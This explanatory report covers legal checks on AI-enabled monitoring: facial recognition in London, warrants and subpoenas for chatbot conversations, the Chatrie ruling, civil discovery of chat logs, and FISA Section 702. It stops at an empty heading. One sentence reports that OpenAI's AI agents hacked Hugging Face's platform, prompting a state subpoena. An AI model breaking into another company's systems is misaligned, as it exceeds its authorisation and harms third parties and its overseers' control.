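# Oversight of AI-enabled monitoring of users and developers: warrants, audits and court review

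## Who monitors whom, and what are the checks?

Oversight of AI-enabled monitoring is the set of checks meant to keep those who monitor others with artificial intelligence (AI) within the law. Monitoring here means systematically collecting or examining what people or organisations do, whether a person or software does it. The monitor may be a police force, an AI company, a regulator or an auditor. Governments have monitored people for centuries, but someone had to read each letter and listen to each call, which limited how much they could take in. Software that recognises faces, reads messages and searches records has removed much of that limit. AI has also introduced new monitors, as companies that sell AI chatbots scan what their users write and public authorities have begun to examine those companies.

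### Four relationships

London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition to monitor the public. Software compares the faces of people passing street cameras with a watchlist of people who are wanted by the police or courts, or who must obey court-imposed conditions. When it finds a likely match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. It immediately deletes everyone else's face data. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports more than three million faces scanned, 962 arrests and ten false positives, or people wrongly flagged, in the year to September 2025. The force calculates its error rate of 0.0003 per cent as a share of all faces scanned, nearly all of which belong to people not on the watchlist. There was about one false positive for every hundred arrests. LBC's *Smile! You're on facial recognition*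 reported that the force planned to expand its use of the technology by installing fixed cameras in December 2026 on Oxford Street, which draws about half a million visitors a day.

In an earlier false positive, in February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson on his way home from volunteering with an anti-knife-crime charity and told him he was a wanted man. They held him for half an hour and tried to take his fingerprints before photographs of his passport persuaded them that he was not. The software had wrongly matched him to his brother, according to Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*.

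Police can also obtain what people tell an AI system from the company that runs it. In 2025 US federal investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several websites that carried child sexual abuse material, and they had only a username. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and had shared some of his prompts (the text a user types) and the answers. In one prompt he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September the investigators obtained a warrant that required OpenAI to identify his account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Such demands are still few but rising fast. OpenAI reported 13 government requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists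 146 for the first half of 2026.

An AI company that monitors its users can report one to the police without a police request or a judge's approval. Such a report is called a referral. Companies commonly screen conversations with a classifier, software that sorts messages into categories such as threatening and harmless, and pass the worrying ones to employees. In September 2026 a Florida woman wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. Anthropic's system flagged the message, human reviewers read it, and the company told the police, who arrested her on a felony charge. She said she had been using Claude as a diary. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* counted at least three such conversations that had reached police since August.

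AI companies also monitor developers who build products on their models. A tutoring app, for example, sends pupils' messages through the AI company's systems, so the company can monitor both the developer and pupils who have no account with it. When a government wants such data, Anthropic asks it to go to the business customer first where possible.

AI developers can themselves be investigated. In October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. A subpoena is a formal demand for records or testimony. It usually doesn't need a judge's approval in advance, but the recipient can ask a court to block it. Bonta's office was looking into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, including an incident in which the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another company's platform, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To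 Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. In other cases, the examiner may be a private auditor hired by the developer, or a regulator with inspection powers, as under the European Union's AI Act.

### Permission beforehand

The earliest check on this monitoring is the warrant, a judge's advance permission for a particular search. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment ordinarily requires one before the government searches private property or private information. A judge may issue a warrant only after finding probable cause, which means factual grounds for suspecting that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe the place officers will search and the things they may seize, a requirement called particularity. The amendment's drafters wanted to rule out general warrants, which let British officers in the colonies search more or less anyone.

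The judge decides alone whether to issue a warrant and normally sees only the officer's sworn statement, since the suspect is not there to dispute it. The judge can sign the warrant, refuse it, or insist on narrower terms.

Particularity protects bystanders as well as suspects. Investigators use a reverse warrant when they have no named suspect and want a company to identify users who match a place, a time or a search term. The ChatGPT warrant was of this kind, but Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thought it properly narrow. It covered only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific answers, so a false positive was very unlikely. She points out that a warrant for everyone who searched for a certain street address might have identified an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering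 a pizza.

It is harder to say whether police need a warrant for data that a company holds. Under the third-party doctrine, information that a person gives to a company generally loses Fourth Amendment protection, and the Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply it to 127 days of mobile-phone location records, reasoning that people don't really choose to share them. In 2026 it took up Google's location data in *Chatrie v. United States*. The Stored Communications Act adds statutory protections that vary with the kind of data.

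In practice, much depends on the legal process a company requires before it releases data. OpenAI (2026) releases the content of conversations to US police only on a warrant or its equivalent, but it releases other account information on a subpoena, which does not require probable cause. In the first half of 2026 it received 620 requests for such non-content data, more than four times the number for content. In an emergency, the company may disclose data without a legal order if it believes that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, so the company decides whether disclosure is justified, rather than a judge. It seems to have done this sparingly, providing data in response to one of ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025.

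Many kinds of monitoring need no judge's permission. Parliament has passed no law specifically on facial recognition, so British police forces write their own policies for it. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has authorised the monitoring of public posts on nine social media platforms. The check beforehand was a privacy impact assessment, which the law requires but the agency's own department prepares and approves.

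### Supervision while it runs

Once monitoring is under way, a court can supervise it only if someone keeps the court informed. A US judge who authorises a wiretap can require progress reports and stop the tap if they no longer justify it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules for whole foreign intelligence programmes, and the government has to report its own violations to the court. The judges can demand changes or refuse to renew a programme, but they see mostly what officials report to them.

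An audit log records who looked at what data, when and on what stated ground. The computer system makes an entry each time an officer runs a query, meaning a search of data the agency has already collected, so the record does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. This fills a gap left by warrants, because an officer can misuse even a lawfully built database, for example to look up a former partner. Supervisors or auditors check whether the stated grounds hold up in a sample of entries, but they cannot tell a false reason from a true one without going to the case file. Their remedies are mostly internal. They can withdraw someone's access, or refer the matter for discipline or prosecution.

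All of this depends on somebody reading the log. In England and Wales, national rules require police forces to audit a share of their retrospective facial recognition searches, which compare a stored image, often from a security camera, with police photographs. Only two forces had audited the correct number, and seven had not appointed an auditor, according to HeadTopics' *Police Facial Recognition Oversight Failings Raise Public Confidence Risks*, a second-hand summary of a police inspectorate's report.

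### Review afterwards

An inspector general independently investigates a US government agency from within and reports to its head and to Congress. Inspectors general choose most of their own subjects. They can obtain internal documents and question staff, so they often see far more than an outside judge does. However, they can only make recommendations, and if the agency ignores these, Congress has to apply pressure.

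For companies, the nearest equivalent is an independent audit. An outside party with no other financial tie to the company checks whether it complies with the law or with its own commitments. The auditor sees what the contract or statute entitles it to see, then gives an opinion. If the opinion is unfavorable, only the company's management, a regulator or a court can order changes.

Court review after the event has the strongest remedies. Both sides put their case, and the judge can often compel the monitor to produce evidence. The judge can declare the monitoring unlawful and forbid it, award compensation, or in a criminal trial exclude what the police found. But someone has to bring the case, and to do that they must know a monitor has singled them out. Thompson knew because officers stopped him in the street. People whose posts appear in ICE's daily reports may never find out, because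 the agency does not plan to notify them directly (IBTimes UK, *ICE Monitors 9 Social Media Platforms in Real Time*, 2026). The programme has still drawn a lawsuit under the First Amendment, which protects free speech (Krištopaitytė, *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*, 2026).

Thompson brought his challenge with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Two judges of the High Court of Justice reviewed the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), and found for the police in April. They said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The police commissioner took the ruling as proof of strong safeguards,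 and stressed in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. Thompson's stop suggests a limit to that safeguard, since officers on the spot held him until he could show who he was.

Thompson has promised to appeal. A higher court can overturn the first ruling, usually by reviewing the law and the evidence already before the first court. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, lost his case against South Wales Police over facial recognition, then won on three grounds at the Court of Appeal in 2020, including that the interference with his privacy was not in accordance with the law. The British government now plans a law on police facial recognition and an oversight body with the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition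 guardrails and oversight*. That body could act without waiting for someone like Thompson to sue.

### Why the monitor's interests matter

Lawmakers and courts designed the classic checks for government agencies, which tend to collect too much and disclose too little. In its plan, for example, ICE asked contractors to report the number of negative references to ICE itself. Companies have other motives, which can conflict. A company may want to keep conversations for commercial use, and the police can later demand whatever it keeps. *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that Google left little for a location warrant to reach when it moved users' location histories onto their own devices. A company may also want to avoid bad publicity about who reads the conversations. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 over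 the review of millions of chats by "strangers" at outside firms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Fear of liability may push a company towards reporting more of its users, now that British Columbia has sued OpenAI for not warning police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Outsiders would struggle to tell if it reported too many, because published figures can omit these referrals, as Anthropic's report on government requests does. An elected attorney general may gain from a well-publicised case against a famous company, whether or not the case is strong. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may want to be hired again, and so has less reason to write a harsh report.

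## When does a government need a warrant to read someone's AI conversations?

The US Supreme Court has never decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects what a person types to a chatbot. Police usually get a warrant anyway, because the leading AI companies ask for one before they release conversations and because a federal statute probably requires it. Whether the Constitution also requires one depends on earlier cases about telephones, bank accounts, email and location records. The Fourth Amendment restricts only governments, so a company can read its users' chats and report them to police without a warrant. Police may then generally look at whatever the company's staff have already seen, also without a warrant.

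### From telephone booths to location records

For most of American history, a "search" meant a physical intrusion, such as entering a house or opening a letter. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), federal agents attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth without trespassing on the caller's property, and the Court still held that they had conducted a search. Its later decisions adopted a test from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, under which the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If officers' conduct is not a search, the Fourth Amendment does not require them to have grounds for it.

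The third-party doctrine grew out of this test. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court reasoned that by showing his cheques and deposit slips to his bank, Miller took the risk that the bank would show them to the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled from his home telephone, which the telephone company needed to connect his calls. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave almost everything people do online unprotected, because it passes through some company.

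In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of emails stored by a commercial provider, so the government needs a warrant to get them. The ruling binds only federal courts in four states, but large technology companies now commonly demand a warrant for content nationwide. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) advises defence lawyers to base their arguments about chat logs on *Warshak*, because a prompt, like an email, is something the user wrote and entrusted to a provider.

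In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location records that police had obtained without a warrant while investigating a string of shop robberies. The Court reasoned that the records were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, and that nobody really chooses to share them, because a phone produces them simply by being on. One phone company had handed over 127 days of records, but the holding covered any demand for seven days or more. The Court left open whether police could take less than that without a warrant.

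### *Chatrie v. United States*

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He had apparently been talking on a mobile phone as he approached, but the police learned little else. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, a type of reverse warrant used to find out from a company who was in a certain place at a certain time. It covered a 150-metre radius around the credit union and directed Google to search its Location History data, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes.

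Google first gave the police anonymous locations for 19 people who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including outside the circle. The police then picked three, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal over the location data.

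In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them. The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to matter. She answered that two hours are enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment has never required officers to collect a minimum amount of information before it applies. The agents in *Katz* recorded just 18 minutes. She also pointed out that the police had chosen their two hours with hindsight, from a complete record of everyone's movements. A two-hour limit restricts the police very little if they can choose any two hours.

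The government also argued that Location History was optional and that only about a third of Google's account holders had switched it on. Kagan replied that Google had prompted users repeatedly, warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not say in the prompt how often it would record their location. Nearly everything on a smartphone requires an opt-in, including sending an email. In her view, people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

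Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result through property law. He thinks the *Katz* test has no basis in the Constitution and leaves judges to guess what society finds reasonable. The Fourth Amendment protects "papers" and "effects", and he concluded that the location data was one of Chatrie's effects. Google's terms called the data the user's own information and let him edit, export or delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. A chat history that its user can reread, export and delete would seem to qualify as an effect too.

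Justice Samuel Alito dissented, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined parts of his opinion. He saw Google as being in the same position as Miller's bank, because it had received the data from a willing customer and used it for its own business, including advertising. He also complained that the majority had given no way to tell protected records from unprotected ones, since card payments can reveal as much about a person's life as location data can. He gave a person's Google search history as an example of records that the third-party doctrine still covers. Prosecutors who want chat logs without a warrant can argue that the same rule applies to prompts because they are just longer searches.

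Kagan's opinion favors users in that argument but doesn't settle it. She compared Location History with emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. A chat log fits that description at least as well. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) quotes Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, as saying that police could point to AI companies' training their models on users' chats as a sign that the chats aren't private. But Google used Location History to improve its apps, and the majority did not think that this removed users' protection.

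The justices left the validity of the Virginia warrant to the court of appeals, which must decide whether each stage rested on probable cause and described its target with enough particularity. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled at once that the later stages failed. The warrant stated only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list, gave no criteria, and did not require them to return to a judge. Officers first asked for the additional data on all 19 people and cut the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine people they settled on had gone to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

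The appeals court also had to reconsider the good-faith exception, under which judges generally admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turns out to be defective. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will almost certainly defeat Chatrie. The first people whom police find through a new kind of reverse warrant are therefore likely to have the evidence used against them, even if a court finds the warrant defective.

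### What the Stored Communications Act adds

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 because it feared that the Constitution might not protect data in a company's hands. Under the Act, the government needs only a subpoena for basic account records, such as a user's name, address, payment details and times of use. For other non-content records, such as the addresses a user has corresponded with, it needs a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation, which is a lower standard than probable cause.

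The government ordinarily needs a warrant to read the content of messages, but the Stored Communications Act lets it obtain messages more than 180 days old with a subpoena or court order. On some readings, the same is true of messages the user has already opened. *Warshak* held these exceptions unconstitutional. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes replacing them with one warrant rule for all content.

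Lawmakers wrote the Act in 1986 with email and rented computer time in mind, so it isn't obvious that it covers a conversation with software. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. For more than twenty years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end, and they have treated search queries and completed web forms as content. The chatbot's reply is content too, because the Act defines content as any information about a message's substance or meaning. She also points out that the agent cited the Act when he applied for the Maine warrant to identify the ChatGPT user who had asked about Sherlock Holmes, although she allows that he may have copied the wording from a template.

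An email provider carries messages between other people, whereas a prompt goes to the AI provider's own software. The Act lets a provider disclose a message if the addressee consents. If OpenAI counts as the addressee of every prompt, it could arguably consent on its own behalf and give conversations to the police without a warrant. A court might well reject that reading on the grounds that users are addressing a tool and not the company's staff, and that it would remove protection from most of what people send to a remote computer. Even if a court accepted it, the exception would allow OpenAI to disclose conversations but would not let the government force it to.

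For now, company policy fills the gap. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) commits the company to telling users about a demand before it complies, except where the law forbids this or in exceptional circumstances such as danger. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with an Irish subsidiary, which requires a judge's order before it gives data to the Irish police. Police from other countries generally have to go through the Irish authorities. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a vaguer policy. As Pfefferkorn notes, it asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which doesn't commit it to requiring a warrant for content.

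### A reverse warrant for a prompt

With the Maine warrant, police sought one person whose exact words they already had. A broader warrant would raise the questions that *Chatrie* left open. Suppose a warehouse in Ohio burns down after someone closes the valve that feeds its sprinklers. Detectives have no suspect, but the valve is an uncommon model, and they wonder whether the arsonist asked a chatbot how to close it. They ask a judge for a warrant, with the same three stages as in *Chatrie*, that would make an AI company identify everyone who asked about closing that valve in the thirty days before the fire.

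The company first has to search every user's conversations. Suppose it finds 200 accounts and gives the police the matching prompts without names. Prompts are less anonymous than location points on a map because people include details about their lives. One user might mention that he manages a cold store in Dayton, and another that her landlord won't call a plumber. The police may therefore learn who some of these users are before asking for any names.

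Probable cause is hard to show here, and the trial judge and the government in *Chatrie* disagreed about what it requires. The judge thought police needed grounds to search every person in the area, according to the digital rights group EFF. The valve warrant fails that standard because nearly all of the 200 are innocent. The government thought police only had to show that the company's database probably contained useful evidence. The detectives have a weak case even by that standard. The Virginia robber seemed to be using a phone as he approached the credit union, but nobody saw the arsonist consult a chatbot, and he may have read the manual instead.

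The particularity requirement is just as awkward to apply, because people can ask the same question in hundreds of ways. A search for one exact phrase would miss most of them. A search by meaning would need software to select the prompts that were close enough, so the warrant's reach would depend on the company's classifier rather than the judge. The agents in Maine avoided this problem because they had the text of the prompt and ChatGPT's replies.

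A judge could require evidence that the arsonist used this particular chatbot and that ordinary detective work had failed. She could also require a written matching rule, limit the search to users in Ohio, and ask the company for only the number of matches before police read any prompts. If there were 200, she could narrow the terms or refuse to go further.

The police would next want the rest of each conversation for context, or perhaps the user's whole history. Plumbers, building managers, insurance inspectors and a novelist might all have asked about the valve, and their histories could also cover an illness or a divorce. Jackson's objection to officers choosing for themselves matters most here. The judge could make the detectives come back with a written reason for each account they want to examine, and let them see only the conversation that contains the prompt.

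The detectives ought to have probable cause against particular people before they ask for names. Someone who asked about the valve and, an hour later, about how quickly neighbours notice a warehouse fire would probably meet that standard, but someone who asked only about the valve would not. The judge could cap the number of names, order the police to delete everything else, and require them to notify the people they identified.

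Several of these conditions resemble law professor Paul Ohm's proposal for judges to oversee geofence searches and for a cap on the number of people police may identify. But he would prohibit reverse searches by default and at first allow only geofence warrants, so the valve warrant would be illegal under his scheme. One federal appeals court, whose rulings bind federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has held that geofence warrants are general warrants, which no amount of supervision can make lawful. That court seems unlikely to accept a prompt warrant.

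State courts disagree about the closest existing equivalent, warrants to identify everyone who typed a certain search term. Colorado's supreme court held in *People v. Seymour* (2023) that people have a privacy interest in their search history under the state constitution, and that such warrants need especially exacting scrutiny because searching is a form of expression. In 2025 Pennsylvania's highest court held that police needed no warrant, a ruling that the law firm Paul, Weiss contrasts with Colorado's. *Chatrie* makes the Pennsylvania ruling harder to defend but doesn't overrule it.

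OpenAI could also resist. Its policy is to accept only requests that unambiguously identify an account, which the Ohio detectives could not do. But a court order overrides company policy, so OpenAI would have to ask a judge to cancel the warrant. Google's experience suggests that the first few cases matter a great deal. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and they eventually made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. The warrants stopped only when Google moved the data onto users' own devices.

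### How often governments ask

No published record suggests that any AI company has yet answered a broad reverse warrant. OpenAI supplied data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content it received in the second half of 2025. Those 62 covered 84 accounts, so few requests can have covered more than two accounts. A year earlier, it supplied data for 10 of 13 requests, covering 17 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months, while content requests nearly doubled. These totals exclude national security demands, which US law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

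Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* shows two government requests for content in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts. The company supplied data for both.

The other warrants that have become public named a known suspect. In January 2026 the FBI obtained one for the Grok conversations of Simon Tuck, whom it accused of harassing and threatening a woman's husband. The FBI received the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. In June a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man named Kim, who was charged with securities fraud. Kim had used AI tools to research his own case and argued that the search would expose his defence. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that the judge did not decide whether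 it would, but allowed him to claim privilege over particular items later.

Police can also bypass the company by reading the conversations on a suspect's phone. In one vandalism case described by the Congressional Research Service, the suspect gave police his passcode and agreed to a search, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens. Companies cannot count these searches in their transparency reports, so the published figures understate how often police read people's AI conversations.

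### Civil lawsuits and the case for a privilege

Private litigants can seek AI conversations without a warrant or probable cause, because each side in an American civil case can demand evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a California judge ordered the company to give his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Later that month OpenAI (2026) published rules for civil demands, promising to notify users before disclosing anything where legally possible and appropriate.

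The largest demand for AI conversations so far has come from the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased or marked as temporary. That order did not give anyone the right to read them. The court later relaxed it for new conversations, but the logs already saved stayed available for the lawsuit. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give its opponents 20 million conversations, with details that identified the users removed. It rejected OpenAI's objection that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case. This one civil order covered far more conversations than all the government requests that OpenAI has reported, though confidentiality rules also protected the conversations. Removing identifying details gives less protection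 to people whose prompts reveal who they are, like the cold-store manager in Dayton.

Attorney-client privilege can keep a conversation out of a case even when the government has a valid warrant. It protects clients' confidential communications with their lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled that a criminal defendant could not claim it for his conversations with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant had no reasonable expectation that the conversations would stay confidential. Someone who pastes their lawyer's advice into a chatbot may also lose the privilege that covered the advice.

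Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a new "AI privilege", saying that talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer. There is a serious argument for this. The law protects conversations with therapists because people benefit from speaking frankly and won't do so without that protection. Many people now tell a chatbot what they would once have told a professional, and those who can't afford a professional have the most to lose if prosecutors can read those conversations.

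But unlike a chatbot, a doctor or lawyer owes legal duties to the client and can lose their licence. Every privilege also keeps relevant evidence from the court, and one that covered all AI conversations would keep out an enormous amount. It could have prevented the FBI from getting Tuck's prompts. Lawmakers could add an exception for people planning crimes, as there is for lawyers' clients, but a judge would often have to read the chats to decide whether it applied. AI companies also have an interest in a broad privilege, since it could help them withhold logs that show how their products behaved.

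A narrower rule, extending attorney-client privilege to chatbots that clients use on a lawyer's instructions, would avoid most of these problems. The privilege already covers some outsiders who help a lawyer advise a client, such as interpreters and accountants, and Rakoff left open whether it might also cover a chatbot used this way. The rule wouldn't help people who turn to a chatbot because they have no lawyer. They would have to rely on the warrant requirement, under which police can read the conversation once they have shown probable cause.

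## How far do courts restrain secret surveillance programmes?

A detective who wants to read someone's emails must convince a judge that there are grounds to search the account. US intelligence agencies targeting foreigners abroad instead work under a set of rules that a secret court approves each year. They collect the messages of hundreds of thousands of people, including any that Americans sent them. The court has repeatedly forced changes to the rules, but it doesn't choose or approve individual targets, and it learns of violations mostly from the government.

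### Two kinds of approval

In the 1970s a Senate committee found that US agencies had spied on Americans for years because of their political views. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Chief Justice picks its eleven members from among federal trial judges, who also keep their regular cases. They normally hear only the government's side, in secret. If they refuse a surveillance application, the government can appeal to a separate court of review.

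The court's original job was to approve surveillance of one target at a time. For an individual order, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the phone line or account in question. This differs from the probable cause behind a police warrant because it mainly concerns whom the target works for. In 2025 the court issued 278 such orders covering about 606 targets, 49 of them Americans, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. ("Americans" here includes permanent residents and US companies.)

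The second kind of approval began with a dispute over surveillance of foreigners whose messages pass through American companies. In 2007 the court insisted on approving each target itself, and the Bush administration complained that this took too many staff and left gaps in its intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress sided with the administration and added Section 702 to FISA in 2008. Under Section 702, the court approves the rules of the whole programme for up to a year, and the agencies pick the targets. They picked an estimated 349,823 in 2025, more than 570 times the number under individual orders.

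### One year of Section 702

The government filed its yearly application on 17 January 2025, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The main document in the application is a certification, in which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence describe the kinds of intelligence they want. In 2025 these covered international terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments. The application also included targeting rules on whose messages an agency may collect, minimisation rules on what it may keep and share about Americans, and querying rules on how its staff may search the results.

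The judge checks all this against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and reads a year's worth of reports on violations. The court approved the application on 18 March. In February it had refused a separate certification on drug trafficking because the rules of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) omitted FISA's stricter test for information about Americans. The government added the wording, and the court approved the new version in April.

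From then on the agencies ran the programme themselves. Suppose an NSA analyst suspects that a broker in Dubai is buying centrifuge parts for a foreign weapons programme. The analyst writes down the facts showing that the broker is a foreigner, is abroad and is likely to have information on weapons proliferation. The NSA can then require the broker's American email provider to hand over his messages. No judge sees his name, though Justice Department lawyers review the decision afterwards. The provider may challenge the demand before the court. If the provider loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt.

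The broker also writes to a pump salesman in Milwaukee. The NSA is not allowed to target the salesman, but it now has every email between the two men, which agencies call incidental collection. Intelligence reports would normally refer to the salesman only as "a U.S. person".

The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own open national security investigations, about 3 per cent of all targets. If the broker is one of those targets, an FBI agent can query the salesman's name. The agent must have specific grounds to expect the query to return foreign intelligence, write them down, and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer, but does not need a judge's approval. The Justice Department audits the query within 180 days, and the court hears about it only if someone finds a violation. The judge has the reports of any violations when the government applies again the next year.

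The programme may well cover AI companies. The law applies to any firm that offers the public computer storage or processing, which seems to include a company that hosts chatbot conversations. The broker's questions to a chatbot could then be as easy to collect as his emails.

### How often judges refuse

Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp, and one set of figures supports them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 it filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and the court approved them all.

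But the government has to submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling, and it can revise or drop the draft if a judge objects. The courts' own figures include these drafts. Of 257 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025, judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and three outright. They changed or refused nearly two in five, up from about a quarter of the same kinds of application in 2024. In one refusal, in January 2025, the FBI had asked to use a classified technique without showing probable cause for every place it would monitor.

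These figures are hard to interpret, because a modification can be as minor as an extra reporting duty or a shorter time limit. But the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains in its report for 2024 that they leave out cases in which the government added facts to its application after a judge's questions. James Boasberg, a former judge on the court, said at a conference covered by Law360 that judges ask, for example, how the FBI knows that the target, "as opposed to his wife", will use a computer.

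One-sided hearings seem a bigger problem than the approval rate, because a judge can spot a weak argument but has no way to notice a fact that the government has left out. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, four times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. Since 2024 applicants have had to certify that they have included any information that weakens their case, but the court still relies on the officials who want the order to disclose it.

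Congress partly addressed this in 2015, when it told the court to appoint outside advocates in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. The advocates are security-cleared lawyers or technical experts who can argue for privacy. The court made seven appointments in 2024. A 2024 law also requires an advocate in the yearly Section 702 review, unless the court finds this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. But advocates have no client and can't appeal if they lose. In most cases about a single target, nobody argues against the government.

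### What the court did about violations

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's opinions show more of its influence than its statistics do. In 2011 the government admitted to Judge John Bates that the NSA's collection from internet cables picked up bundles of messages, including some unrelated to any target. Bates concluded that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and that its rules for handling the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court had been approving the programme for years without knowing this. Bates complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme.

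The NSA agreed to segregate the riskiest bundles and delete them sooner, and Bates approved the new rules within two months.

In 2018 Judge Boasberg found the FBI's querying rules inadequate. Agents had run tens of thousands of improper searches, and they did not record which queries concerned Americans or write down their reasons. The outside advocates proposed that agents give a written reason before reading the results of a query about an American, and Boasberg agreed. The government appealed, lost in 2019 and changed its rules. Agents now have to give a written reason because of that ruling, which is probably the best evidence that advocates make a difference.

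However, the court didn't shut down collection in either case, and new problems followed. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned that an FBI filtering tool let agents search Section 702 data without keeping the required records, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reported that the FBI later switched the tool off. In its March 2026 ruling the court told agencies to re-engineer their filter tools, according to government talking points described by The American Prospect (2026). The ruling was still secret in December, although the law requires a review within 180 days of whether important opinions can be published.

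The court is therefore fairly good at correcting rules once it knows what has gone wrong, but it has no investigators of its own to discover problems.

### The law has lapsed, but collection continues

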